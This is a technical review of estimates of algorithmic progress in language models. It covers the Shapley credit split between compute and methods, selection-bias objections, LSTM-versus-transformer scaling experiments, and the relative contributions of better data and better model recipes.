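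Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two factors gives a 22-billion-fold rise in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count equally, the growth in compute used accounts for about 58 per cent of that rise.

### Splitting the credit between compute and methods

The team also used Shapley values, a technique from cooperative game theory, to divide up the improvement in perplexity itself. Dividing it up is difficult because the benefit of one change depends on which other changes have already taken place.

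Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100 and a new one has 20. More compute alone would have lowered the old model's perplexity to 40, and better methods alone to 60. If compute is added first, it lowers perplexity by 60 points and methods then lower it by another 20. If methods are added first, they lower it by 40 points and compute then lowers it by another 40. The Shapley value is each factor's average contribution over the possible orders, so compute gets 50 points and methods get 30, or 62.5 and 37.5 per cent of the total.

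Ho and colleagues applied this to four factors: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. These can be arranged in 24 orders. They used the fitted formula to predict perplexity at each step. The table adds up the factors' shares for some pairs of models. RNNs and LSTMs are older networks that read text one token at a time.

| Older model | Newer model | Share from more parameters and data | Share from better methods |
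|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| RNN (2012) | Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

Across all the pairs, scaling accounts for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, so their contribution depends on the time between the two models. Only a year separates the transformer from GPT-2, and in that year developers greatly increased the size of their models. The low algorithmic shares for recent pairs therefore do not mean that researchers had run out of ideas. When the team allowed the rate of algorithmic progress to change in 2018, the estimated rate was slightly higher after that year.

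A Shapley split is little help in judging whether better methods depended on compute. If a method works only in large models, its benefit requires both the method and the larger scale, and averaging over the orders in which the two could be added divides that joint benefit between them.

### Later estimates

Studies from 2025 used broader measures of performance than perplexity, and most estimated faster progress. They also captured some of the gains from training after the main run, which the 2024 study left out.

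| Study | Data | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, perplexity on three test texts | Statistical model | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%, preprint); 1.5 to 64 (90%, conference) |
| Scher, 2025 | Existing models, grouped by capability | Lines through the cheapest models | 16-fold (median); 20-fold (overall guess) | 2 to 200 (80%, for the overall guess) |
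| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Statistical model, with the effect of compute taken from three model families | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across families) |
| *Rosetta Stone*, 2025 | Same | Lines through the cheapest models | 10-fold (median) | 2 to 400 (across capability levels) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Length of tasks that models can complete | Statistical model, with the effect of compute taken from two model families | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 37 (95%) |

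The figures for Scher come from Epoch AI's survey of the estimates. The *Rosetta Stone* rows come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so the study combined 38 of them on one scale. It gave each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to best match the published results. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50 per cent on it.

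The study then related a model's capability $S$ to its training compute $C$:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The slope $k$ is the effect of compute, and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate $k$, the team compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share one training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year. The total capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, so better methods would account for roughly half of the rise. That is well above their share in most of the Shapley splits, though those splits cover a different period and use a different measure.

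Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used time horizons compiled by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. Within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, models trained with one per cent more compute had time horizons about 0.45 per cent longer. At that rate, doubling the time horizon every seven months requires effective compute to grow about 14-fold a year. Real training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods would account for the remaining factor of about 3.5.

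### How the two methods go wrong

The simpler of the two methods is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models to measure how fast the compute fell. This requires no formula for how capability depends on compute, but few models qualify, and the result can change greatly with the level chosen. In the 2024 dataset, the halving time was 5.9 months for models about as good as GPT-2 and 14.9 months for models about as good as Megatron-LM, a larger model from the same year.

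The *Rosetta Stone* study drew such lines for bands of capability 0.3 units wide. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gave a 400-fold fall in compute per year, and the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave a 10-fold fall. A band of that width covers about half a year of progress at the frontier, so two models in it are not really equally good. Short gaps between releases can also distort the estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the compute required falls by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, per year.

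A statistical model uses far more of the data, but it has to separate two trends that rose together. Developers used more compute nearly every year while methods improved, so few AI models show the effect of one without the other. The estimate of progress therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate the effect of compute. From the same capability scores, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports 6-fold progress a year when $k$ is taken from the Llama families, 2.7-fold when it is taken from all models at once, and 20-fold when the effects of compute and time are estimated together in an ordinary regression. The 2.7-fold figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, which makes compute look more powerful than it is.

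The estimate also varies between model families. The slope for Llama 2 implies 4-fold progress a year, while the slope for Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. The team found the 20-fold figure suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it. Because $k$ is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest error in $k$ changes the result a lot.

### Whitfill's objection

The 2024 formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is hard to believe and can seriously bias the estimate. Developers choose how much to scale up after seeing how well their methods work, so scale and quality are likely to be correlated.

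To show the effect, Whitfill leaves out model size and the floor and takes logarithms:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta g_D t - \beta \varepsilon$$

The new term $\varepsilon$ is how far a developer's methods are ahead of that year's average. Researchers cannot observe it, so they fit the equation without it. They then get the rate of progress by dividing the yearly fall in $\ln L$ by their estimate of $\beta$.

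If the best-funded developers have both the most data and the best methods, their losses are low for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole difference to data. This makes the estimate of $\beta$ too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. Conversely, a developer with better methods may already be ahead with a modest amount of data and see no need to pay for more. The estimate of $\beta$ is then too low, and progress appears faster than it was.

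Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year. The fit gave 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact figures depend on his assumption about how much developers differ.

As evidence of the real direction, he cites controlled experiments of the Chinchilla type, which put $\beta$ at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. If selection explains the whole gap, progress was about nine times slower than estimated. This factor divides the logarithmic growth rate, so compute requirements would halve about every six years instead of every 8 months, and the 22,000-fold total would shrink to about threefold.

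Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and there are good reasons to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a curve without a floor, and they got a similarly low exponent for compute from controlled experiments. Ho and colleagues offer another explanation. Most of their models fall in a range of compute where the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish a low exponent from a high one using their data.

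Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his survey for Epoch AI. He replies that several different approaches all find that compute requirements fall several-fold a year, which he doubts is a coincidence. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, with earlier GPT models. It took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, and the comparison suggests 2- to 5-fold progress a year. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the main run, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

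The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approaches are not fully independent. Both *Rosetta Stone* and the time-horizon study use Epoch AI's data and rely on Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute. But using a single model family does answer part of Whitfill's objection, because the training methods stay the same within the family, so differences between developers' methods cannot distort the estimate. Several-fold progress a year therefore seems more likely than the about 12 per cent implied by the ninefold correction, though these studies leave the exact rate very uncertain. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers set the compute and the methods themselves.

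## From LSTMs to transformers: efficiency gains that grow with compute

The 22,000-fold estimate assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every budget. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needed. At small budgets, all the improvements they tried together cut compute by a factor of about 8. They argue that most of the rest of the 22,000-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule, which both help more as the budget grows. The switch to transformers is far more important in their figures.

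An LSTM (long short-term memory) network keeps a fixed-size summary of what it has read and updates it after each token. It can use a detail from the start of a passage at the end only if that detail survives every update in between. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, keeps a separate set of numbers for every token, and a mechanism called attention lets each token use information directly from any earlier one. During training, a transformer can also process all the tokens of a passage at once, which makes it much faster on modern chips. These comparisons count FLOPs, so they do not include this speed advantage.

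### Small gains that do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In an ablation, researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. For each replacement, they retuned the learning rate, then measured how much compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach.

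| Modern choice, compared with the older one | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. The position encoding represents each token's place in the passage, and the activation function is a simple non-linear step inside each layer.

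Estimates of algorithmic progress usually assume that the gains from separate changes multiply. To check this, the team built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, with the older version of every component in the table except the optimiser. If the gains multiplied, the retro transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The individual gains from all the changes, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7, but the measured combined gain was 7.9.

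The team suggests that the parts of a modern network suit one another, so an old part does more harm there than it did in a network of its own period. Each gain, measured singly, would then look too large. But the size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. Curves fitted to many runs give 1.33 and 7.9, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9, and 2.7 is not very far from 3.55.

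Either way, the gains are small. For improvements it could not test, the team used estimates from other studies: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times larger.

### Three curves

The team then trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers of many sizes on C4, a collection of web pages, using 40 tokens per parameter. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. By the $6ND$ formula, the transformer runs took from about $6 \times 10^{14}$ to $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, and the largest LSTM run took about $10^{17}$. For each design, the team fitted a power law to the lowest reducible loss at each compute budget, using the same loss floor of 1.9 for all three.

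| Network | Fitted reducible loss | Fall for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | $39.7\,C^{-0.067}$ | 14.3% |
| Retro transformer | $74.9\,C^{-0.089}$ | 18.5% |
| Modern transformer | $86.2\,C^{-0.093}$ | 19.3% |

The two transformers improve with compute at nearly the same rate, which suggests that years of refining the design made the curve hardly any steeper. The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter, so its disadvantage grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. The team estimates that the gap was about 77-fold at the compute budgets of notable models in 2017.

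Only the 7.9-fold gap lies within the range of the experiments. On the published curves, a 29-fold gap corresponds to a loss of about 4.3. An LSTM would need roughly $10^{18}$ FLOPs to reach that loss, about ten times the compute used in the team's largest LSTM run.

Droppo and Elibol found a similar pattern in an older experiment on recorded speech, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021). They too subtracted a common floor, and got exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformers improved faster as they grew.

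### Why the gain grows

Suppose the reducible loss is $aC^{-p}$ with the old method and $bC^{-q}$ with the new one. A developer trains a model the old way with compute $C$. To match it, the new method needs an amount of compute $C_{\text{new}}$ that satisfies

$$b\,C_{\text{new}}^{-q} = a\,C^{-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_{\text{new}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,p/q}$$

The gain is the old budget divided by the new one:

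$$f(C) = \frac{C}{C_{\text{new}}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1 - p/q}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out, so the gain is the same at every budget. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the gain grows with $C$ for as long as both power laws hold. With the exponents for LSTMs and modern transformers, $1 - p/q$ is $1 - 0.067/0.093$, or 0.28, so a thousandfold larger budget multiplies the gain by about 7. With the exponents for speech, it is 0.15, so the same increase in budget would multiply the gain by only about 3.

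An LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOPs has a reducible loss of $39.7 \times (10^{16})^{-0.067}$, or 3.36. A modern transformer reaches the same loss with $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPs, an efficiency gain of about 7 times. An LSTM trained with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs would have a reducible loss of 1.31, which a modern transformer would reach with $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, a gain of about 365 times.

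The formula looks different if the budget $C$ belongs to the new method, as in the definition by Davidson and colleagues. The gain is then proportional to $C^{\,q/p - 1}$, and the power is 0.39 instead of 0.28. At large budgets this makes a big difference:

| Budget (FLOPs) | Gain if an LSTM has this budget | Gain if a modern transformer has it |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 7 | 15 |
| $10^{19}$ | 49 | 220 |
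| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 365 | 3,600 |

### How the total reaches 3,360

At their 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain over LSTMs of about 3,360. They divide it into three factors, whose rounded values multiply to slightly more:

| Change | Factor | Share of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 72% |
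| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements treated as scale-invariant | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent changes together account for a factor of about 1,309, or 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. That total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold progress a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with the 2.8-fold estimated by Ho and colleagues. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. The team suggests that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the rest.

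The figure of 88 per cent somewhat overstates the importance of scale, because it counts the whole factor of 352 as scale-dependent, although a good part of the transformer's advantage also exists at small budgets. Excluding the 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3 leaves a factor of about 425 that appears only with more compute. That is still about three quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The total also depends on which model's budget is held fixed. The published curves give a gain close to 3,360 only if the transformer has the budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, as in the last column of the previous table. Matching that transformer with an LSTM would take about $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. But the paper's formal definition of the gain fixes the budget of the old method, here the LSTM, and the same curves then give about 365. Both calculations are legitimate, but the smaller number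 estimates how much compute a developer with an LSTM and a 2023 budget could have saved.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the experiments used about 1/65,000 of the 2023 compute budget. The LSTM curve has to be extrapolated much further, from about $10^{17}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs, or more than eight orders of magnitude. Nobody has trained an LSTM near that scale.

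Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total a lot. When the team varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, keeping the LSTM's measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the coefficient, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. Gundlach and colleagues give more weight to the narrower range, because the second procedure also changes the predicted losses at budgets where they have measurements. They also report that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total in every case. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that most of the gain came from those two changes than they do for any particular total.

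The total has already changed once. The abstract in the programme of ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work, gives 6,930, twice the figure in their revised paper. The share attributed to scale-dependent changes was close to 90 per cent in both.

An LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning, though the team did search for the best learning rate separately for each design, testing eight candidates at each of eleven sizes. It also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every scale. Earlier LSTM recipes recommended dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but it worsened a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. For transformers, the exponent of 0.093 agrees with the 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found.

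But no comparable check exists for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge finding very little research on scaling them. The field needed years to learn how to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved the LSTM. If the LSTM's true exponent were only slightly higher, about 0.074 instead of 0.067, the total would fall to 485, the low end of the narrower range. As a precedent, the team notes that researchers long believed SGD was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings.

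A network that reads tokens in sequence can scale well. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that xLSTM, a modern redesign of the LSTM, gives a better trade-off between loss and training compute than the transformer. This suggests that the gain from 2012 to 2023 came from research on network design in general, not from attention alone. It does not make the 2012 baseline unfair, since xLSTM did not exist then.

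The experiments also leave out data and everything that happens after the main training run. Gundlach and colleagues reply that a large 2024 comparison found most older web datasets to be within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. But they accept that data can affect scaling exponents, and the same comparison found a tenfold gain for its own new dataset.

In his 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives an idea of how much this omission could matter. Nanochat, a small open-source model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs 73 dollars to train, compared with about 43,000 dollars for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. These are guesses, and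 Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. But better data almost certainly helped, because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to and nanochat from selected educational text. A study that measures only the loss on a fixed collection of web pages would miss much of that benefit.

Byrnes also thinks methods for reading longer passages must account for some of the progress Ho and colleagues measured. Gundlach's team trained its models on passages of only 128 tokens, too short for such methods to matter.

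### The baseline decides the rate of progress

If an efficiency gain grows with compute, its yearly growth is a poor measure of how fast researchers are finding better methods. In a hypothetical example from Byrnes, developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger with 2025 compute than with 2018 compute, an analyst who still uses the LSTM as the baseline will record a further tenfold gain in efficiency, even though the algorithm has not changed since 2018.

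Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models show no growth in efficiency, because the team assumes that the mixture-of-experts design gives a twofold gain at every budget. The 63 per cent follows from the exponents. Measured at a fixed transformer budget $C$, the gain over an LSTM is proportional to $C^{0.39}$, so it grows by 63 per cent in any year in which compute grows about 3.5-fold.

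The estimate that compute requirements halve every eight months may partly reflect this effect. Its formula assumes that all models from a given year are equally efficient, so it can mistake the growing benefit of an old invention for a series of new inventions. The benefit is still real, since a developer who trained a transformer in 2023 got a far better model than an LSTM would have been. But much of the measured progress would not have happened if training budgets had stopped growing in 2018.

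*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, quantifies this using the first version of Gundlach's results. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the growing compute budgets of that period. At a constant budget of $10^{18}$ FLOPs it rose 155-fold, and nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers. The compute needed for a given loss would have halved about every 13 months at the constant budget, compared with every 7 months at the growing budgets.

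### Sorting other improvements by scale

Before Gundlach's paper, Jack Sanderson, Henry Josephson and three others at the University of Chicago had tried to sort improvements in a similar way. They call a method compute-independent if it already helps at small scale, and compute-dependent if it brings little benefit, or even does harm, until the compute budget is large. They class the transformer and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation and rotary position encoding as compute-independent (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). From published results, they estimated gains of 10- to 50-fold or more for the largest compute-dependent advances. The compute-independent methods they tested gave a combined gain of 3.5-fold. Josephson roughly estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain.

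Sanderson's team and Gundlach's team use different definitions. A method that gives a gain of 5 at a small budget and 500 at a large one is compute-independent by Sanderson's definition, because its benefit appears early, but scale-dependent by Gundlach's. By Gundlach's measurements, the transformer is such a method. It was already several times as efficient as the LSTM at about $10^{15}$ FLOPs, which a single H100 would perform in about two seconds at the speed given earlier.

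Sanderson's team also tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2, the larger with about twice as many parameters. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some of the network's internal calculations, had a gain of 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.93 in the larger. For sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones, the gain rose from 0.52 to 0.96. These increases fit the team's theory, but neither method beat the ordinary transformer at either size. The combined gain from the compute-independent methods fell from 3.5 to 1.8. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, those methods would help little in a large model. Gundlach's curves for retro and modern transformers, which cover many more sizes, show no such decline.

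### Do mixture-of-experts gains grow?

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can have very many parameters but use only a small fraction of them for each token, so it stores more without much more arithmetic. In most of the comparisons that Gundlach and colleagues found in the literature, the training gain was 2 or less, so they use a constant factor of 2.

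Forethought argues that this is too low and that the gain grows with compute. One of its two sources is *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), which fitted a formula for the gain to many training runs. In the formula, the gain depends mainly on the share of experts the model uses for each token, and a larger compute budget strengthens that effect. For a model that uses 3.1 per cent of its experts at a time, the formula predicts a more than 7-fold gain at $10^{22}$ FLOPs. Forethought's other source is a 2024 study of models with many small experts, which estimated a 20-fold gain at $10^{20}$ FLOPs.

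These figures do not agree well. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) gives an example at the same $10^{20}$ FLOPs with a saving of 40 per cent, a gain of about 1.7. Published gains at this budget therefore differ by a factor of 12, which is more than the growth with scale that any of the studies reports. The designs also differ. A mixture of experts can have a few large experts or hundreds of small ones, and there is no reason to expect the same gain from both.

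If a mixture-of-experts design lowers the coefficient of the loss curve without changing its exponent, the growing-gain formula gives a constant gain for that design. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) explains theoretically when this should happen. But a developer can also use more experts, and activate a smaller share of them at a time, as the budget grows. Each new model then follows a better loss curve than the last, so the gain rises with compute even if no single curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the gains from such recipes may depend on scale, but exclude them because they came into use after 2023.

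A constant factor of 2 therefore seems too low for the most recent designs, though the evidence does not show how fast the gain grows. If the gain does grow, recent models have also become more efficient relative to ordinary transformers, and the flat line in the team's example should slope upwards.

### Do large developers gain most?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained much more from new algorithms than developers with small ones. At $10^{16}$ FLOPs, they estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. They describe gains in the tens of thousands for frontier developers, although their revised total is 3,360-fold.

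This claim about compute-equivalent gain follows directly from the difference in exponents, but how much the difference matters for competition is less clear. Suppose one developer has a thousand times the compute of another. The fitted curves put the larger developer's reducible loss 37 per cent below the smaller one's if both train LSTMs, and 47 per cent below if both train modern transformers. The switch to transformers widened the gap, but most of it already existed with LSTMs and came from the difference in compute.

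We also can't infer from the history of the LSTM who will benefit from the next improvement. Small developers adopted the transformer long ago too. The later refinements that Gundlach's team tested help by roughly the same factor at every compute budget, so they favour neither small nor large developers. Of the changes since 2017 covered by this evidence, only the Chinchilla rule, and perhaps the newer mixture-of-experts designs, clearly brought larger gains to developers with more compute.

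Large developers may have an advantage in finding improvements as well as in using them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers without much compute may discard a scale-dependent method after a small trial. Forethought adds that a large budget makes such a method easy to notice. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so a laboratory would need less skill to recognize the improvement.

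Tom Davidson, whose work on compute-equivalent gains is discussed above, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though fewer developers now train at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

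The LSTM experiments give Davidson some support. Gundlach's team measured the difference between the two curves using models with under 30 million parameters, on eight older chips. Small, well-tuned runs can apparently show that a proposed method's advantage grows with scale. But the team knew in advance that the transformer was the design to test. A laboratory looking for the next such design has to try many candidates without knowing which will improve with scale, and more chips let it try more of them at more sizes.

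## Better data against better models: an experiment with recipes from 2019 to 2025

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same collection of web pages, so their experiments could not measure the contribution of better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied data and models separately. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ FLOPs, they found that six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12.0, while six years of improvements in models cut it by a factor of 3.7.

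For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose an open model recipe and a public text collection to represent public knowledge at the time. A recipe is everything except the data, including the network design, optimiser, initial parameter values and learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model's performance. Patel and Han then trained old recipes on new text and new recipes on old text, with compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs. The largest budget is about six hours on one H100 at the chip speed used earlier.

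### Why loss could not be the yardstick

Loss on a fixed test text is a fair measure when all the models were trained on the same data. Otherwise, a model has an advantage on any text that resembles its own training data, even if it is no more capable. In *It's All Training* (2026), a study led by the French company Pleias, a model with about 600 million parameters reached a low loss on English Wikipedia by training on the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times. Even after further training on how to answer multiple-choice questions, it scored 24 per cent on MMLU, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

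Developers still use loss to track their own models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that loss on the company's internal codebase fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. But it cautions that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities, because of the data OpenAI trained them on.

Patel and Han therefore scored their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. These scores are noisier than loss. To reduce the noise, they repeated runs with different random seeds, which change things like the initial parameter values.

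### Why 12.0 times 3.7 is not the total

On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined and models for one third. Over the six years, the gains average 51 per cent a year from data and 24 per cent from models. Multiplying the two six-year gains gives about 44-fold, but Patel and Han put the joint gain at 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to only about 15-fold over the same period. Their rate is also well below the 2.8-fold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published results.

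The smaller total is possible because Patel and Han measured scores and then converted them into compute. They found that the effects of data and models on the score mostly add up, and an additive formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variance. Suppose the 2019 combination scores $s(C)$ with compute $C$, better data add $d$ points and better models add $m$ points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so that $s(C) = a + k \ln C$, the gains are

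$$G_{\text{data}} = e^{d/k}, \qquad G_{\text{models}} = e^{m/k}, \qquad G_{\text{both}} = e^{(d+m)/k} = G_{\text{data}} \times G_{\text{models}}$$

The gains multiply only because the line is straight. Suppose instead that the old combination scores 30 with $10^{18}$ FLOPs, 33 with $10^{19}$ and 39 with $10^{20}$. At $10^{18}$ FLOPs, better data alone add 3 points, a gain of 10, and so do better models alone. Together they add 6 points, for a score of 36. The old combination would need about $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs to reach that score, so the joint gain is about 32 rather than 100. A curve that steepens like this is plausible for small models, whose scores start close to chance on multiple-choice tests. Noise in the scores could also explain part of the gap between 44 and 15.

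The 88 per cent is weaker evidence than it seems for Patel and Han's conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. If two improvements each added 10 points alone but 30 together, an additive formula would still account for 95 per cent of the variance among the four combinations.

### What a small experiment leaves out

The largest budget, $10^{19}$ FLOPs, was about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. At that scale, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules recommend the same model size, so the factor of 3.7 cannot include the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule, one of the most valuable improvements of the period. It also excludes any gain from mixture-of-experts designs, because OLMo-2 does not use one. Patel and Han also name learning-rate tuning, which contributed to the error in the Kaplan rule, as a source of uncertainty.

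Patel and Han still think model research matters, mainly because it made large budgets usable at all. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the research has gone into preventing this. They give the placement of normalisation layers and Flash Attention as examples. The argument is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test it, because it compares recipes at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, where the old ones still work.

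### Millidge's argument, and what "better" data means

The AI researcher Beren Millidge had earlier proposed much the same experiment in his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He suggested training a 2022 design and a 2025 design on data from each year with the same compute, and expected most of the gain to come from the data. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and algorithms, and Millidge wants them to count data separately.

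His main example is Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. He considers its architecture and training set-up practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, yet it performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which were more plentiful and closer to the skills that people test. The example cannot separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, but Patel and Han's result also supports his explanation.

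Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century. Developers have moved from training on nearly uncurated web pages to training on text that resembles exam questions, so the models do better on exams. He writes that Llama 2 probably knows more than newer models about obscure forum posts from 2008, but that nobody measures this kind of knowledge.

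Some of the factor of 12.0 may come from a closer match between the training text and the test, because UltraFineWeb's classifier selects pages that should improve a model's performance, and OLMES measures performance with questions of a familiar kind. The ranking of collections also changes with the test. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on twelve benchmarks. UltraFineWeb scored 13.0, below the 13.8 of DCLM, a collection released a year earlier.

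Gundlach's and Millidge's findings are compatible, because Gundlach's paper calculated its gains from loss and made no claim about capabilities more broadly. One of Gundlach's co-authors made this point in reply to readers who took the results as evidence against Millidge because they seemed to leave only a factor of about 3 over eleven years to be explained by data.

### Filtering when compute is plentiful

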